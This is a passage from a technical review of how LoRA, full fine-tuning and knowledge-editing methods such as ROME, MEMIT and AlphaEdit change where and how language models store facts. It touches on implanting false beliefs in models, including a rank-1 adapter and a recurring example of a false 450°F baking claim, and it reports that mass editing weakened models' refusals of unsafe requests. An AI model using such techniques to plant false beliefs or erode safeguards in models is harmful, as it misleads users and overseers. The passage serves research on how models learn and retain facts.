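W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points along a direction v, multiplies the result by a number σ, and writes it to the output along a direction u. The directions are called singular vectors and the numbers singular values. All the v's are at right angles to one another, as are all the u's. The pieces are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, so the first few are the matrix's strongest effects.

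In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the singular vectors and singular values of weight matrices before and after training in LLaMA 2 7B and RoBERTa. After full fine-tuning, each of the strongest singular vectors closely matched one in the original matrix and had a similar singular value. After LoRA, some of the strongest singular vectors matched none of the originals. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these new vectors intruder dimensions.

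They detect them by taking the strongest ten singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix and comparing each with every singular vector of the original. The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A vector y is an intruder if

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the original singular vectors and ε is a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

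In a space with many dimensions, a vector can be unlike each of the original directions even though together they span the whole space. In two dimensions, its cosine with at least one of them, ignoring the sign, is always at least 0.707. But in 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all the original directions has a cosine of only 1/√4096, or 1/64, with each of them.

LLaMA 2 models fine-tuned with LoRA on code or mathematics had intruder dimensions at ranks as high as 256, while full fine-tuning almost never produced them. At rank 2,048, the mathematics model had none and resembled a fully fine-tuned model.

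To find out whether intruders do any harm, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of the strongest one in each matrix after training:

W_new = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

W₀ is the original matrix, ΔW is the update, and σuvᵀ is the intruder's piece of the fine-tuned matrix. Setting λ to 1 leaves the intruder unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes it. In a LLaMA 2 model trained on mathematics at rank 256, setting λ to 0.3 lowered test accuracy by 0.1 per cent but reversed a third of the forgetting, measured as the rise in prediction error on text like the pretraining data. Weakening original singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse. The intruders were therefore causing forgetting, and their full strength added little to accuracy on the new task.

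The number of intruders depends heavily on how developers configure LoRA. When α, the constant in LoRA's scaling factor α/r, was fixed at 8, intruders appeared at every rank. Setting α = 2r produced fewer intruders, and the models forgot less while scoring equally well on the trained task. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, and at high enough rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, each task added new intruders, and the LoRA models lost their earlier abilities faster than the fully fine-tuned one.

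### When an update becomes an intruder

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, use the singular values of the original matrix to predict how strong an update must be to create an intruder. Suppose an adapter adds one new piece in a random direction. If the piece is weak, it only tilts the existing singular vectors slightly. Above a critical strength, it splits off as a leading singular vector of its own. For a square matrix, their formula for the critical strength simplifies to

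θ* = 1/φ(z), where φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over all the singular values σᵢ

and z is a number just above the largest singular value.

For example, suppose the largest of several thousand singular values is 1, half of the others are close to 0, and the other half are 0.8. At z = 1.01, those near 0 contribute 0.99 each and those at 0.8 contribute 2.66 each, so φ is about 1.82 and the critical strength is about 0.55. A new piece slightly more than half as strong as the matrix's strongest original piece can therefore become an intruder. The threshold is lower when more of the singular values are close to the largest one.

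Xie and Alanwar tested the prediction on 18 adapters. In 9,840 scans of individual weight matrices, they multiplied the adapter's update by a range of factors and recorded the factor at which the first intruder appeared. The prediction was within a factor of two of this measured threshold in 82 per cent of scans. Assigning every matrix the median measured threshold of its adapter would achieve 83 per cent, but finding the median requires running the scans first, and it can't distinguish one matrix from another. The formula separated matrices with intruders from those without, scoring 0.89 on average, where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. It also worked on six adapters trained by other people. Its main error was that it usually predicted a somewhat higher threshold than the measured one.

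The threshold also explains why full fine-tuning avoids intruders. Full fine-tuning spread each update over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5 7B and 345 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the strongest new piece typically reached less than 1 per cent of the critical strength. LoRA concentrates a similar amount of change in at most r directions, so individual pieces can cross the threshold. Direction also matters. When Xie and Alanwar built artificial updates along a matrix's own strongest directions, no intruder appeared at any strength.

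In another experiment, they amplified an adapter only in the layers predicted to be above the threshold, or only in the remaining layers, adding the same total change each time. They measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. In Mistral 7B, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they amplified the layers above the threshold, but only to 39 for the others. In the Qwen and Llama models, the damage differed between the two cases by a factor of only about 1.5.

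Developers can reduce the damage by weakening the whole update. Halving the learning rate for the Mistral adapter cut the share of layers above the threshold from 91 to 27 per cent and reduced forgetting, without hurting performance on the trained task.

None of this measures belief, because a model that had come to believe the 450°F claim might predict Wikipedia as well as before. And if a model's perplexity is 9,340, it can barely predict ordinary text, so there is little point in testing its beliefs about cakes. It would be more informative to weaken the intruder dimensions in a model trained on the cake documents and see whether its answers, probe readings and oven code reverted to 350°F together.

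### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), the best-known comparison of the two methods, tested them on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 prompt-response pairs or about 20 billion tokens of text. At the usual low ranks, LoRA models learned less about the new subject than fully fine-tuned models but kept more of their other abilities, which makes LoRA an obvious candidate for preserving a model's existing factual knowledge.

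Shuttleworth and colleagues found that in RoBERTa, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task, so the difference isn't simply the result of LoRA learning less. For LLaMA 2, they measured forgetting with three benchmarks, of which only one, a set of school science questions, depends much on facts. The other two test whether a model can choose a sensible continuation and work out what a pronoun refers to.

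John Schulman and others published *LoRA Without Regret* in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. They found that LoRA can close the learning gap with full fine-tuning if the dataset is not too large for the adapter's capacity. The adapters should cover the feed-forward blocks as well as attention, and the learning rate should be about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Large batches (more examples processed between updates) hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank doesn't fix this. In reinforcement learning, where each example supplies very little information, limited capacity hardly matters. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing these results, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, estimates that LoRA uses about 67 per cent of the compute of full fine-tuning.

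LoRA doesn't always match full fine-tuning, even on a small dataset. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to follow multi-step procedures in conversations with customers. On insurance claims, with only 2,700 training conversations, an AI judge gave the fully fine-tuned model an average of 4.47 for completing the task and the LoRA model 2.10, even at rank 128. Raising the rank from 32 to 128 helped only slightly. A poorly chosen learning rate can exaggerate such gaps, because LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning is, as *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes.

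### Low rank and superficial change

Some of these results could be read as showing that LoRA teaches a model how to talk, while full fine-tuning changes what it knows. The clearest support comes from the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), which compares the two methods for training Qwen3-8B to play fictional characters. With LoRA, the model easily learned the format of the dialogues and how to address other characters, but absorbed little about the characters' world. A higher learning rate helped the model absorb more but also caused overfitting, and the developers chose full fine-tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* also cites evidence that LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does during instruction training.

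But low rank doesn't by itself make a change superficial, as the toy model of the Eiffel Tower shows. Suppose an early matrix W receives a vector k of length 1 that stands for the tower, and produces Wk = (1, 0), the state for Paris. Adding the rank-1 matrix (−1, 1)kᵀ to W gives

(W + (−1, 1)kᵀ)k = (1, 0) + (−1, 1) = (0, 1)

which is the state for Rome. This is Update A. The late weights that Update B changed form a single row, so that change also has rank 1. The two updates have the same rank, although one changes what the model represents and the other changes only a readout.

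Results from real models support this. A rank-1 adapter can implant a false belief in a large language model, and *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) treats adapters as a practical but limited store for new facts. A low-rank adapter can fit a small dataset, and a single claim about cakes contains very little information, however many documents repeat it. The insurance procedures and fictional worlds that LoRA learned badly contain much more. LoRA may have struggled with them because of how much the model had to learn, rather than because of a limit on how deeply LoRA can change it.

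Intruder dimensions are also evidence that low-rank changes aren't necessarily superficial. LoRA can add a few strong effects that the original matrix lacked, while full fine-tuning makes many slight adjustments to existing ones. LoRA could easily look like the more drastic method if we judged by the weights alone.

None of these comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning tests belief. The role-playing study comes closest because it concerns knowledge, but a model can learn the rules of a fictional world without treating them as true. An experimenter could test belief directly by training two copies of a model on the 450°F documents, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, until both gave 450°F equally often, and then running all four tests of belief on each. Without that matching, a copy that had only learned the claim less well would seem to hold a shallower belief.

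## Writing facts into chosen layers

In ordinary fine-tuning, the training procedure determines how much each layer changes. In knowledge editing, an experimenter picks a layer, computes a change to its weights that should make the model state a new fact, and checks how the model's other answers change. If the location thesis is right, a fact written into the middle layers should change every answer that depends on it, while a fact written near the top should change only the wording of an answer.

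### Causal tracing

Editors usually choose the layer by causal tracing, the method that linked the recall of facts in GPT-2 XL to feed-forward blocks in its middle layers. Meng and colleagues add noise to the name of a subject, such as "Space Needle", to disrupt the model's answer, "Seattle". They then restore one activation at a time. An activation's tracing effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of the original answer.

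Restoring feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues also restored single activations while keeping that token's later feed-forward outputs corrupted. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but those in higher layers kept most of theirs. The lowest layers therefore seem to matter mainly through the feed-forward blocks above them.

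### ROME and the layer as a store

ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing, changes the second matrix, W, in one of these blocks. W receives a vector k from the inner layer and outputs v = Wk. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key that identifies the subject and v as a value that holds the information retrieved about that subject, so an edit changes W to give one key a new value.

To find the key, they run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts, read k at the name's last token, and take the average. To find the value, they use gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the Space Needle remains the same kind of thing. Only then do they change the weights:

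W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is the sum of kkᵀ over many existing keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. Of all the matrices that map k to v, W′ changes the values of the existing keys least, measured by squared error.

The toy model of the Eiffel Tower shows what C contributes. As before, (1, 0) stands for Paris and (0, 1) for Rome. Let the tower's key be (1, 1) and the Louvre's (1, 0), and let W have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so that it places both buildings in Paris. Suppose the first entry of a key is typically twice as large as the second in ordinary text, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), its product with k is 1.25, and the edit adds

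(−0.8, 0.8)ᵀ(0.25, 1)

to W. The tower's value changes by 1.25 × (−0.8, 0.8) = (−1, 1), which puts it in Rome. The Louvre's changes by only 0.25 × (−0.8, 0.8), to (0.8, 0.2), so its score still favours Paris. Without C, the Louvre would have moved to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to Rome. C makes the edit rely on the part of the tower's key that other subjects use less.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that they built for this. The table gives results for 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

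| Method | Edited prompt (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, limited weight change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The edits also affected the text the model generated freely. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he often collaborated with a fellow physician, Joseph Lister. Edits generalised best around layer 18 of 48, close to the layers that tracing had identified, whereas editing attention in the late layers made the model merely repeat the new statement. This is the best evidence from editing that the location of an update decides whether a model's beliefs change or only its outputs.

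### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads its changes over several layers and can write thousands together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts the best compromise between new facts and old ones. If K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, and K₀ holds the keys to preserve, the change to W is

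Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

With the same C in place of K₀K₀ᵀ, this formula moves the Eiffel Tower five ninths of the way to Rome and the Louvre one ninth of the way. ROME moved the Eiffel Tower all the way and the Louvre one fifth of the way.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, remove the compromise by restricting the directions an edit may use. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, find the directions that these keys hardly use, and build a matrix P that projects onto those directions. Because PK₀ = 0, an update of the form ΔP satisfies

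(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and so leaves the values of all the collected keys unchanged. If the Louvre's key (1, 0) were the only one to protect, P would discard the first entry of every key. The edit would act only through the second entry, where the Louvre has a zero, and the Louvre would stay exactly where it was.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, made in successive batches, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 98.9 per cent of edited prompts with AlphaEdit and 65.7 per cent with MEMIT. But on prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was more probable only 67.9 per cent of the time after AlphaEdit's changes, down from 89.5 per cent before editing. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and it is approximate even for those, because Fang and colleagues treat directions that the keys use only slightly as unused.

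Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results and then edited up to 10,000 facts. Performance held for up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and made them less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

### Tracing does not predict where edits work

Meng and colleagues had compared averages: the layers with the largest average tracing effects were roughly those where edits generalised best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the link holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. At nine depths from layer 1 to layer 28, they measured each fact's tracing effect and then used ROME to write a false answer into the same layer. They scored each edit by how much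 of the possible improvement it achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how well it could be edited was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and close to zero at most other layers. If editing works by replacing a fact where it is stored, facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be the easiest to edit there. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

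The 94.7 per cent is less informative than it looks. ROME's average score exceeded 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance must come from failures there. ROME fails at the last layer because it changes what a block writes at the subject's name, and no later attention block can carry that change to the position where the model answers. The near-perfect scores at the other layers left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with scores for paraphrases and similar subjects, with GPT-2 XL, and with another dataset.

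They also made the editing task more like tracing. In some versions they erased or strengthened a fact the model already had. In the version closest to tracing, they trained the model to give the correct answer even when noise had corrupted the subject's name. Across all versions and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2 per cent of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one layer can override what several others contribute. Tracing still shows which activations carry a fact while the model recalls it. But a successful edit at those layers does not confirm that the fact was stored there, because edits at other layers also succeed. ROME's success therefore no longer supports the location thesis, though Meng and colleagues' finding about late attention still holds.

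Choosing a layer still matters, but the best choice seems to depend more on the model than on the fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a variant of ROME to edit each fact in five datasets at every layer of three models. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best across a dataset, which they call a golden layer. The two strategies did not differ significantly in five of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and most of the other gaps were small. The largest gaps were on a dataset of biographies, where rewrite accuracy in GPT-2 XL was 82.6 per cent with the golden layer, 89.0 with the best layer for each fact and 68.9 with layers chosen by causal tracing. They also propose a way to find golden layers that requires less computation, using gradients to estimate each layer's influence without making any edits.

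Nobody knows exactly what the models in these experiments learned in pretraining. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) avoids this problem by training six-layer models from scratch on invented facts, such as object 48 for relation 2 of subject 125. Activation patching at the subject pointed to the first layer, which was also where ROME worked best. Ordinary fine-tuning depended much less on the layer, since training only the attention weights or only the feed-forward weights of any single layer was enough to change a fact. When ten facts were changed, training the last layer best preserved the others, which the patching results did not predict. Patching may be a better guide for ROME because both act on the subject's token, whereas gradient training can also change how later positions use the information they receive.

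### A changed fact or a changed sentence

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also name the Tiber as the nearest river. Such consequences, called ripple effects, help show whether an edit has changed a fact or only the answer to one question. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) cite two benchmarks, MQuAKE and Cohen and colleagues' RippleEdits, in which edited models could recall the new facts but failed to use them in multi-step questions.

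One reason to expect this is that ROME chooses v to make the model give the new answer to one kind of prompt, so v need not resemble the state the model would have if it had learned about a tower in Rome. Even the reverse of a statement needs its own edit. For example, changing the city the model gives for the Space Needle does not change which landmark it names for Seattle.

Iofinova and Alistarh built the dependencies into their data, so they could measure ripple effects exactly. In one dataset, a subject's first attribute always determined its second. ROME succeeded in changing the first attribute every time, and the second changed to match in 90 per cent of cases. When they fine-tuned a model to give the same first attribute for every subject, the second often did not change. Full fine-tuning left it almost entirely intact, while low-rank updates changed it more. This is the opposite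 of what one would expect if restricting updates to low rank made their effects superficial.

The choice of layers also affected whether the second attribute changed with the first. Training the first layer's attention weights or the last layer's feed-forward weights tended to change the first attribute without the second, which is not the pattern the location thesis predicts.

In another dataset, the dependency had two steps: a person works at a company, the company is in a town, and so the person lives in that town. Editing the employer almost never changed the town, whichever method was used. This was probably because the model had never learned the rule, so it couldn't infer the new town from the new employer. It could store facts about only 80,000 subjects, compared with 120,000 when there were no such dependencies, which suggests that it had memorised each person's town separately.

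### Training only the early or late layers

ROME computes its change in one step, whereas fine-tuning makes many small adjustments. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* compares locations for fine-tuning in Llama 3.1 8B. Its experiments train adapters in either the first 16 layers or the last 16, using either CounterFact's false statements or a list of invented names and telephone numbers.

Adapters in the early half of the layers generally stored more facts than those in the late half, which reached capacity sooner as the number of facts grew. On CounterFact, early adapters sometimes did better than adapters in every layer. The difference was less consistent for telephone numbers. Feed-forward adapters did better than attention adapters in every setting. Some low-rank adapters in selected layers failed to train reliably.

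These results suggest that early layers are a better place to store facts, but late layers could store them too. The scores measured only whether the model reproduced a number or preferred the false answer. A model with a higher-scoring early adapter may have memorised more sentences without being any better at using them in other contexts.

### Moving a memorised fact to another layer

Dai and colleagues tested separately whether models memorised facts and whether they could use them. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on short questions about facts from biomedical and academic databases, most of which the models did not know. For instance, a model might learn that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. A chaining question asks which drug targets proteins that embryos express. An intersection question gives two entities and asks for something linked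 to both, so its answer is often one the model has already learned to give.

When a model failed on a question, Dai and colleagues copied its vectors for the entity in the question from one layer into another and let the computation continue. This method, which they call self-patching, can deliver a representation to layers that would not otherwise have received it, without adding information from outside the model. The table gives biomedical results, using the most effective choice of layers for the patched columns.

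| Model | Trained facts (%) | Chaining (%) | Chaining, patched (%) | Intersection (%) | Intersection, patched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 44.0 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 50.4 | 77.4 | 95.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.4 | 10.2 | 31.6 | 87.4 | 97.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6 | 18.2 | 45.8 | 79.5 | 92.1 |

The models had memorised almost every fact but could seldom chain two together. The patched scores are an upper limit, because finding the best layers requires knowing the correct answers. In Qwen2.5 7B, vectors from an unrelated fact raised chaining only to 19.4 per cent, so disturbing the network doesn't explain the whole gain. Asking the model to reason step by step raised chaining to 39.0 per cent.

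The most useful vectors came from one group of early layers and one group of late layers, and both helped when moved into the middle layers. The late group fits Biran and colleagues' finding that models sometimes retrieve an intermediate answer too late to use it. The early group does not fit that finding, because its information was available before the middle layers ran, but not in a form that they used. This may also help explain why Balesni and colleagues' models still failed to combine facts that training had put in the right order.

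Dai and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that pulls the entity's vector at the network's halfway point towards its vector three quarters of the way up. Accuracy on chaining questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about 20 per cent in two Llama models, with no loss of memorisation. Applying the same term between two late layers helped little or not at all. Because the training facts were the same, this is good evidence that the depth at which a representation becomes available affects what the model can do with it.

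### Whether edits survive later training

A fact that the model has absorbed should also survive training on something else. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, wrote false facts into GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned it on unrelated material, such as web text or film reviews. The model generally lost the edited facts more readily than facts from pretraining. Its recall of pretraining facts fell to about 80 per cent after editing and stayed there through all four kinds of later training. Its recall of edited facts depended much more on the training material. Edits made with ROME lasted best when that material was short factual statements like those in CounterFact, and lasted poorly when it was in other formats.

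Wen and Zhang also varied which layers the later training could change. After an edit at layer 10, training a window of five layers did the most damage when the window was centred on layer 10, and less when it did not include that layer.

In another experiment, they edited layer 1 and then trained only the layers above a threshold. With the threshold at layer 40 of 48, edited facts survived as often as pretraining facts, but more edited facts disappeared when the threshold was lower. If the embeddings were also frozen, the activations from layer 1 up to the threshold could not have changed for the same prompt. The edit was still present in the lower layers, but the retrained upper layers no longer turned it into the new answer. Pretraining facts passed through the same upper layers and mostly survived, perhaps because the model has more than one way to retrieve them.

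### Using a fact and believing it

The depth of an update therefore affects how far a new fact generalises, mainly by determining which later computations can use it. This does not establish the location thesis, which holds that updating earlier layers changes what the model believes. AlphaEdit writes facts into feed-forward layers identified by causal tracing, yet Slocum and colleagues found that it did not make models believe the facts deeply.

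Using a fact in a chain of reasoning does not amount to believing it either. A model that combines two memorised facts about proteins has passed one kind of indirect test, but it might abandon either fact as soon as a user disagreed. Dai and colleagues chose facts that their models mostly did not know, so the new facts rarely conflicted with what the models had already learned. The false statements in CounterFact do conflict with what a model has learned, but most experiments with them record only which answer the model prefers.

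## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Developers often fine-tune models on facts that are new to the models, such as a company's records or last month's sports results. Afterward, a model often gives wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly, although in principle it could learn the new facts without losing old ones. Training may have damaged its representations of the old facts, or the model may still represent them but no longer output them.

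### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, designed the experiment that most later work follows. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short factual questions built from Wikidata, such as where a place called Benedict is. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded one answer generated by always choosing the most likely token and 16 sampled with some randomness. They used the resulting 170 answers to each question to place it in one of four categories.

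| Category | Likeliest answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always correct | any | 24 |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes correct | any | 23 |
| WeaklyKnown | never correct | sometimes correct | 17 |
| Unknown | never correct | never correct | 36 |

The categories depend only on outputs, so a model could store an Unknown fact that it never states. But after fine-tuning on other questions, models answered at most 3.2 per cent of Unknown test questions correctly, so they probably stored few such facts.

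Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions. They tested the models on other facts, which a model could know only from pretraining. The models learned the known answers much faster than the unknown ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the models had learned most of the known answers and few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, deleting the Unknown questions from the training set gave almost the same accuracy. After 50 passes the models had learned all the training answers, and test accuracy had fallen most for those trained on the largest share of Unknown questions.

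A linear equation fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of Known training questions that the model has learned to answer, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for Unknown questions. If half the questions are Unknown, learning all the Known answers adds 3.65 percentage points to test accuracy, and then learning all the Unknown ones subtracts 4.15. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of fact that were absent from the training data. It fell most when the model was trained only on Unknown questions. In that case, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions dropped from 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes through the training data.

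### Teaching facts and teaching tone

Teaching a model new facts by fine-tuning, which developers call knowledge injection, often works badly. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after the model's training data ended. The model then answered 11 per cent of exam questions about the articles correctly. When they trained copies of the model to write in ten different tones, such as sarcastic or formal, another model matched the responses to the right tones 96 per cent of the time.

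Nearly 4,000 further runs suggest that fine-tuning can change a model's knowledge as well as its manner, although this result seems to show otherwise. Facts about real things were about as easy to teach as facts about a persona for the model to adopt. The format of the data mattered much more. Question-and-answer pairs taught facts far better than articles did. Numbers were harder to teach than categories. Both the Wikipedia and the tone experiments used LoRA, so the training method doesn't explain the gap between their results.

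Even the models that answered direct questions well were poor at using the new facts in multi-step reasoning, as were the models that Dai and colleagues trained.

### Three explanations for the lost answers

One explanation for the lost answers is that the model learns to answer even when it has nothing to base an answer on, because every training example rewards answering. If so, training changes the model's outputs but leaves the old facts intact, and new facts should do similar harm whatever they are about. Gekhman and colleagues favour this explanation because the damage spread to unrelated kinds of fact.

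According to the capacity explanation, a model has room for only so many facts, so new ones displace old ones. If this is right, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind.

According to the interference explanation, learning a new fact disturbs old facts that the model represents in a similar way. If so, training would change representations, and the damage should depend on how closely the new facts resemble the old ones.

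In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) give good evidence that models learn a habit. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and, in one version, made the answer to every unfamiliar training question either B or C. The model still favoured the right letter on familiar test questions, but as questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C. The researchers call this a blind guess, meaning the single answer distribution with the lowest average error across all the unfamiliar training examples.

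In reinforcement learning, the best response to a question the model can't answer depends on the reward. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so guessing among four options averaged (0.25 × 2) − (0.75 × 3) = −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer carried a 3-point penalty, but increasingly declined when there was no penalty.

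The blind guess applies to questions the model can't answer, so it doesn't explain why a model would lose answers it used to give, unless training also makes familiar questions look unfamiliar. Gekhman and colleagues prevented the late drop in accuracy by replacing the answer to every Unknown training question with "I don't know". But this also removed the new facts from the training data, so all three explanations predict the improvement.

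Old facts could also remain stored while the model stops retrieving them. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) prove that, in a simplified transformer, training on a little-known fact can reduce attention to the subject's name in every question of the same kind. After training on many such facts, the model gives too little attention to the name, which it needs to retrieve what it has stored. This would be a change in readout caused by the attention weights.

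Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, conclude instead that new associations corrupt old ones in the feed-forward blocks. They trained an eight-layer model on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people. Its recall of the old people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, while its attention patterns hardly changed. A small network without attention behaved in much the same way.

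### Training only attention or only feed-forward blocks

If the damage comes from one kind of block, training each kind separately should show which one. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained each kind separately on the same data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, and tested it on other HighlyKnown questions. When they trained all the weights, test accuracy peaked at 93 per cent as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts.

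The table shows the results for different parts of the model. Qwen's feed-forward blocks have two input matrices and one output matrix.

| Weights trained | New facts (%) | Known facts in training (%) | Held-out known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Feed-forward, input matrices only | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| Feed-forward, output matrix only | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
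| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

When only attention was trained, the model learned the question format and kept nearly all of its old facts, but it learned almost none of the new ones. This could mean that attention controls how a model answers, while feed-forward blocks control which facts it stores.

The figures fit the simpler account that Kaplan and colleagues prefer, in which the loss of old facts depends on how many new facts the model learns, wherever it learns them. On a straight line between the attention and feed-forward rows, accuracy on old facts falls by 1.6 points for every 10 points gained on new ones. For the two rows in which only part of the feed-forward block was trained, the line predicts held-out accuracies of 89.4 and 91.9 per cent, close to the measured 88.3 and 91.8. In one exception, training only the query matrices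 in the attention blocks taught the model less than 1 per cent of the new facts, but held-out accuracy was still only 90.1 per cent.

It is also doubtful that attention-only training blocks new facts, because the model may just learn them slowly. Kaplan and colleagues used a single learning rate for all these runs. At that rate, training the feed-forward output matrices taught the model only 8.6 per cent of the new facts, although ROME writes facts reliably by changing one such matrix. A low score in this experiment therefore doesn't show that a matrix can't store facts.

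Other experiments show that attention weights can store facts. Iofinova and Alistarh changed facts in their six-layer models by training the attention weights of a single layer. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer with no feed-forward blocks until it recalled all the facts in its training data. Kaplan and colleagues state, in an appendix on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that training the whole attention block still causes forgetting. They give no figures for this claim, which conflicts with their table for the smaller model. Repeating the attention-only run for longer and at higher learning rates would show whether the model eventually learns the new facts and loses the old ones.

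These comparisons concern modules only. Every run trained its chosen matrices in all the layers, so the results don't test whether depth matters.

### Names that resemble real places

To separate the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Held-out accuracy fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by no more than about 4 points with any number of random identifiers.

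Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like place with tokens from the identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's last-layer vectors for each kind of name were to those for real cities. They then taught the model 10,000 places of each kind.

| Kind of name | Cosine similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy (points) |
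|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

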